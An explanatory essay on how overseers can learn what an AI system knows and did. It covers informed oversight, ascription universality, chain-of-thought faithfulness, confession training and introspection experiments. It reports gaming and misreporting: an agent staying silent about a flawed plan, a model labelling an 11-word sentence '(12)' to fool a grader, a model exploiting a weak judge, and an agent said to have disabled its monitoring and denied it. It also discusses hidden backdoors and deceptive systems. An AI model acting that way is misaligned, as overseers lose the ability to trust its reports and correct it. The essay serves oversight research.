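### Informed oversight

Christiano calls the general difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer rewards an agent for each output y and wants the reward to match the output's true value, U(y). Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that maximising the reward amounts to maximising U(y) only if the reward is an efficient estimate from the agent's point of view (roughly, the agent can't predict the reward's errors). Even an overseer smarter than the agent may fail to give such a reward, because the agent may have thought of something she did not.

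One of Arbital's examples is a Sudoku puzzle. The agent finds a solution and submits part of it. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of her solutions don't match the agent's numbers, so she can't tell whether those numbers belong to a full solution. This is easy to fix, because the agent can give her the rest of its solution to check.

In a harder example, the overseer wants pictures of cats without hidden messages, but she can't tell which pictures contain one. She has to give them all the same score, so she either rewards pictures with messages or fails to reward pictures without them. An agent that hid a message could prove it is there, but no short proof shows that a picture has no message. A commenter on Arbital's page asks how an overseer can get an agent to reveal the arguments against its own output.

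In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers rewarding an agent for its explanations by adding a measure of how informative they are to the overseer's evaluation of its action. This reward can still discourage an explanation that would lower the evaluation. Suppose a flawed plan looks worth 10 points, and explaining the flaw would reduce this to 3 but add a bonus of 4. The agent stays silent, because explaining would get it only 7 points. If the bonus is 8, explaining the flaw gets it 11 points, while a sound plan with no flaw to reveal still gets only 10. The agent then does best by choosing a flawed plan and explaining the flaw. The comment on Arbital's page warns of this second effect, in which the agent picks actions because they give it a lot to explain.

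### Ascription universality

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define what an adequate overseer would have to know. It proposes a property called ascription universality, which is meant to capture the idea that a question-answering system A is better informed than any simpler computation C.

An observer can find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, or may not answer honestly, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, an observer might assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move that it expects a certain line of play to favour black. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, the observer could say that the program knows the number is prime. A method of ascribing beliefs is reasonable if it doesn't do the difficult computation itself.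 Christiano gives no precise test for this and calls it the biggest source of informality in the definition.

The next step is to compare two sets of beliefs. Let E₁ stand for the overseer's expectations, E₂ for those ascribed to C, and E for those of an observer who compares the two. E₁ dominates E₂ if this holds for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs:

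E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

If the overseer dominates C, the observer's expectation of X matches the overseer's, whatever she learns about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose she learns that the overseer gives a pump a 70% chance of lasting ten years, while C acts as if the chance were 20%. Her own estimate should then be 70%. C's lower figure should not change it, because she thinks the overseer has already taken into account any useful information behind it.

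No fixed overseer can dominate every possible computation, so Christiano lets the overseer, written A[C], grow with the computation C. The family of overseers is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C]'s stated beliefs dominate all the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. Ideally, A[C] would need only slightly more resources than C. In the comments, Christiano says the goal is for a system with a budget of k × n to dominate a similar system with a budget of n, for some constant k.

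Christiano's simplest example is a computation that searches for a program that correctly answers past questions, then uses that program on new ones. Suppose the program uses rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer who sees only the program's answers might miss this rule. If she has the past data, she can test the rule against it.

Suppose she first gives the rule a 10% chance of being right. If it is right, then 90% of the time twitching correctly shows whether Bob is lying; otherwise, it does so half the time. In ten past cases, twitching gave the correct answer nine times. This result is about 40 times as likely if the rule is right, so her confidence in the rule rises to about 82%. She can then follow the program's deductions from the rule and reach the same conclusions about new cases.

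The method is harder to apply when the overseer doesn't know what the program's internal quantities represent. Christiano describes a program that fills in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reads its forecast from one cell. The other cells may also contain accurate information about the world, but the overseer has to work out what each row and column stands for. Christiano hopes this is not much harder than finding the program was. He worries more about opaque computations that "just work" than about AI systems that design new computations for reasons they could explain.

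### Objections to the definition

Christiano's definition would offer strong protection if it could be met. Christiano gives the example of C proposing a computer design with a backdoor that an attacker could use. If the backdoor would work, A[C] would know about it. C could still succeed by luck, for example by relying on an assumption that A[C] considers silly but that turns out to be true.

A commenter objected that the equation fails when only the observer knows a fact, such as a random number she has just thought of, because no overseer could know it. The commenter suggested a weaker condition, under which further facts about the two sets of beliefs must not change the observer's estimate once she knows the overseer's. Christiano replied with an example in which this condition fails too. The observer knows which of two pumps a village bought, and the overseer knows how long each will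 last, 4 years for one and 10 for the other. The overseer's estimate for the village's pump is 7 years, but when the observer learns the overseer's estimate for each pump separately, she changes hers to 4 or 10. Christiano accepts that his definition requires the overseer to know everything the observer knows, and would like one that does not.

A related objection is that universality depends on who is judging. To prove anything about a real system, researchers would probably have to take the viewpoint of someone who knows less than they do, and a commenter saw no reason to trust that viewpoint. Christiano replied that it should still be reassuring to learn that someone who knew little chemistry would expect good results from an AI, even though the AI might cause a chemical accident that a chemist would foresee. But Christiano also thought a better definition would avoid the problem. The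 problem affects low-bandwidth oversight in particular, because workers who read only a few words at a time lose access to knowledge they can use only on longer texts.

Another commenter argued that you can't infer an imperfectly rational agent's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how it is irrational. Christiano's definition doesn't require a single correct answer, since the overseer has to dominate the beliefs that every reasonable method would ascribe to C. Ascribing arbitrary extra beliefs to C does no harm, because C is hard to dominate only where its computation has made its beliefs accurate. This answers much of the objection, but it makes the definition depend even more on what counts as "reasonable".

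Evan Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* considers replacing a deceptive system with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. The table does no reasoning, so an inspector who looks only inside it will find no hidden beliefs, yet it is just as dangerous. Distillation could produce something similar if a powerful system selected the answers that a smaller model learns. Hubinger concludes that the training process has to be transparent as well as the finished model. Christiano agreed that the concern was the process that produced the table, since the table itself is easy to dominate.

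### What a record would have to add

Reflection lets an overseer question the text of a computation, but ascription universality also covers beliefs that never appear in the text. The overseers that Christiano considers practical would have access to much more than the text. In one version, debaters share the internal activity of the network they oversee throughout its training. In another, workers use tools that relate the network's internal states to the data it learned from. Christiano thought even these overseers would need some further mechanism to be universal.

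A builder can extend the record to cover a language model's internal activity by keeping the exact version of the model and the full text of each step. The activity depends on the model's weights and the text it reads, so she can recreate it later, with small numerical differences. She could also keep the training data. Inspectors would then have billions of numbers and would need a way to interpret them. In the pump example, they would have to discover that the advertisements had influenced the reply, which is much harder than reading a list of opened pointers.

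### How well written steps reflect the reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a builder can include this text in the record. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the order in their reasoning and instead justified whatever answer they had picked.

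The same paper describes models that made errors in their written steps but still reached the right answer, possibly through steps they had not written down. An inference check would flag the faulty steps, and an inspector might then spend time repairing reasoning that the model never relied on.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question into sub-questions makes a model's written steps more faithful. They used three methods to test a model from the Claude 1.3 generation on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether two bands had the same number of members. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote and answered sub-questions in one continuous text. In the third, factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate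 context, much like Ought's workers, and then used the sub-answers to answer the original question.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, assuming that the answer should change if it depends on the reasoning. They also added misleading features to the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
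|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts was the most faithful method by every measure. The separation seems to have been essential for resisting the misleading prompts, because answering sub-questions in a single context did worse than an ordinary chain of thought. A worker that sees only "How many members did this band have?" can't be influenced by a suggested answer to the original question, unless the sub-question includes the suggestion.

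With example questions but no written reasoning, the model was right 79.7% of the time. Factored decomposition kept only a third of the improvement that a chain of thought made over this. On elementary science questions, it was less accurate than answering without reasoning (85.7% against 88.0%). Even with separate contexts, a bias can enter unseen when the model chooses the sub-questions and when it combines the answers, because it reads the original question both times.

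Models that reason at length still have this problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues put hints in prompts and found that models often used them without mentioning them. If a model picks option C only when the prompt contains a note favouring C, the note caused the choice, and a faithful explanation would mention it. This makes the list of what a worker saw more valuable to an inspector than the worker's account of why it gave its answer. If the false claim on the review page had influenced the model without appearing in its reasoning, the list would still show that the model had opened the page.

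The faithfulness of written reasoning seems to depend on whether the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies that found it tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it. Other studies it cites found signs that larger models' reasoning is less faithful, and that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also concludes that written reasoning is an imperfect channel for oversight.

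The newest models may need to write down less of their reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) studied reasoning that models wrote out on problems in mathematics, science and programming. GPT-6 Astra settled on a correct approach earlier, wrote down only the crucial steps and worked out the elementary ones internally. The researchers could not see Astra's hidden reasoning, so the text they studied may partly be a justification after the fact. In tests on open models, however, such text supported answers about as good as those from the models' native reasoning.

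If this continues, a chain of thought will probably become less useful for finding small errors. A model that multiplies 50 by 5019 internally and writes only the final product leaves no sign of a dropped zero. Separate workspaces help because the answer to 50 × 5019 has to appear in the record, even if the model found it without writing any steps.

A record also lets an inspector test a stated reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a method in which the tester changes the factors a model called decisive in the prompt and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. In the pump example, an inspector could edit the documents so that A has fewer moving parts. If the model still replies "B", the number of parts was not the real reason. She could also swap the two brand names throughout the documents, which might reveal the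 influence of the advertisements. But she would first have to suspect the brand names, and the model's explanation gives her no reason to.

Other researchers look inside the model for unfaithful reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's internal states with the text it writes, across the network's layers and the stages of its reasoning. It hypothesizes that the two develop differently when the reasoning is unfaithful. The difference appears in how meaning moves through the network rather than at any single layer, so a tool that examined only one layer could miss it.

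### Training a model to confess

Another approach is to ask the model what it did, though its answers can't be taken on trust. In October 2026, ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" that an OpenAI agent had falsely denied its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train for honesty directly. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, a system message asked it for a confession. The model listed the instructions it should have followed, judged whether it had followed each one, and noted anything it was unsure about.

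During training, a judging model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that broke the rules in its answer therefore loses no reward by admitting it, unlike the agent that kept quiet about its flawed plan because candour lowered its score. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers asked for a confession in 25% of the training tasks and did not train the model on the task itself in those cases.

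In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model marked its 11-word first sentence "(12)", apparently to persuade the grader that it had counted. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4% on average. This figure includes cases where the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be one in ten if it broke them in 44% of cases, and half if it broke them in 8.8%.

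In a second experiment, OpenAI had a weaker, easily fooled model score both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to exploit this judge, so its answers seemed to improve while a stronger judge found that they were getting worse. Its confessions still became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a judge.

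The method therefore doesn't need an overseer who already knows what the model did, which makes it a promising partial answer to the problem of informed oversight. But it depends on lying being harder than telling the truth, and OpenAI tested this only on a small scale. A more capable model might easily write a convincing false account.

Confessions also miss errors that the model hasn't detected. Most of the failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. The worker who dropped a zero would honestly report no mistake, and the model that favours pump B might do the same. Confessions are most useful for deliberate shortcuts, such as replying without opening a document. An inspector can check such a confession against the record.

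### Whether models can observe their own states

A model could report a hidden influence only if it had some access to its own internal states. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The experiment adds a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's internal activity. The model is told that a "thought" may have been injected and is asked whether it notices one. In control trials, nothing is injected.

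Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept. It did so before writing any text that could have revealed the concept, so it probably did not infer the concept from its own words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false alarms. Lindsey cautions that a model may detect and name the concept correctly and still make up the rest of its report.

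Later experiments found the effect in open models and suggested limits to it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald found that models could often tell that something was unusual but made up an answer about which concept was involved. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a comparable change to the text they read. Models may be detecting that something is odd without knowing its source.

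*Latent Introspection* also found that a model's answer may not show what the model has detected. When researchers injected a concept into open models, the probability of answering "yes" rose, but the models usually still answered "no". If the probability rises from 0.1% to 2%, for example, almost every answer will still be "no", but someone who can see the probabilities will notice the change. These probabilities carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, compared with the roughly 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept perfectly. The signal weakened in the final layer, so an inspector with access to the model's internals can learn more than one who reads only its answers.

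Training can bring out more of this ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa trained models that detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, including ones not seen in training, with no false alarms.

Without such training, a model's denial is weak evidence that a step has no hidden influence. Suppose 10% of the model's steps contain a hidden influence, and the model reports 20% of these influences with no false alarms. The inspector can then trust any report of an influence, but when the model reports none, the chance that the step contains one falls only from 10% to about 8%.

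Real influences may also be harder to detect than these artificial ones. An injected concept disturbs the model's normal activity, but a preference for pump B learned in training is part of that activity, so a model that is good at detecting disturbances might still miss it.
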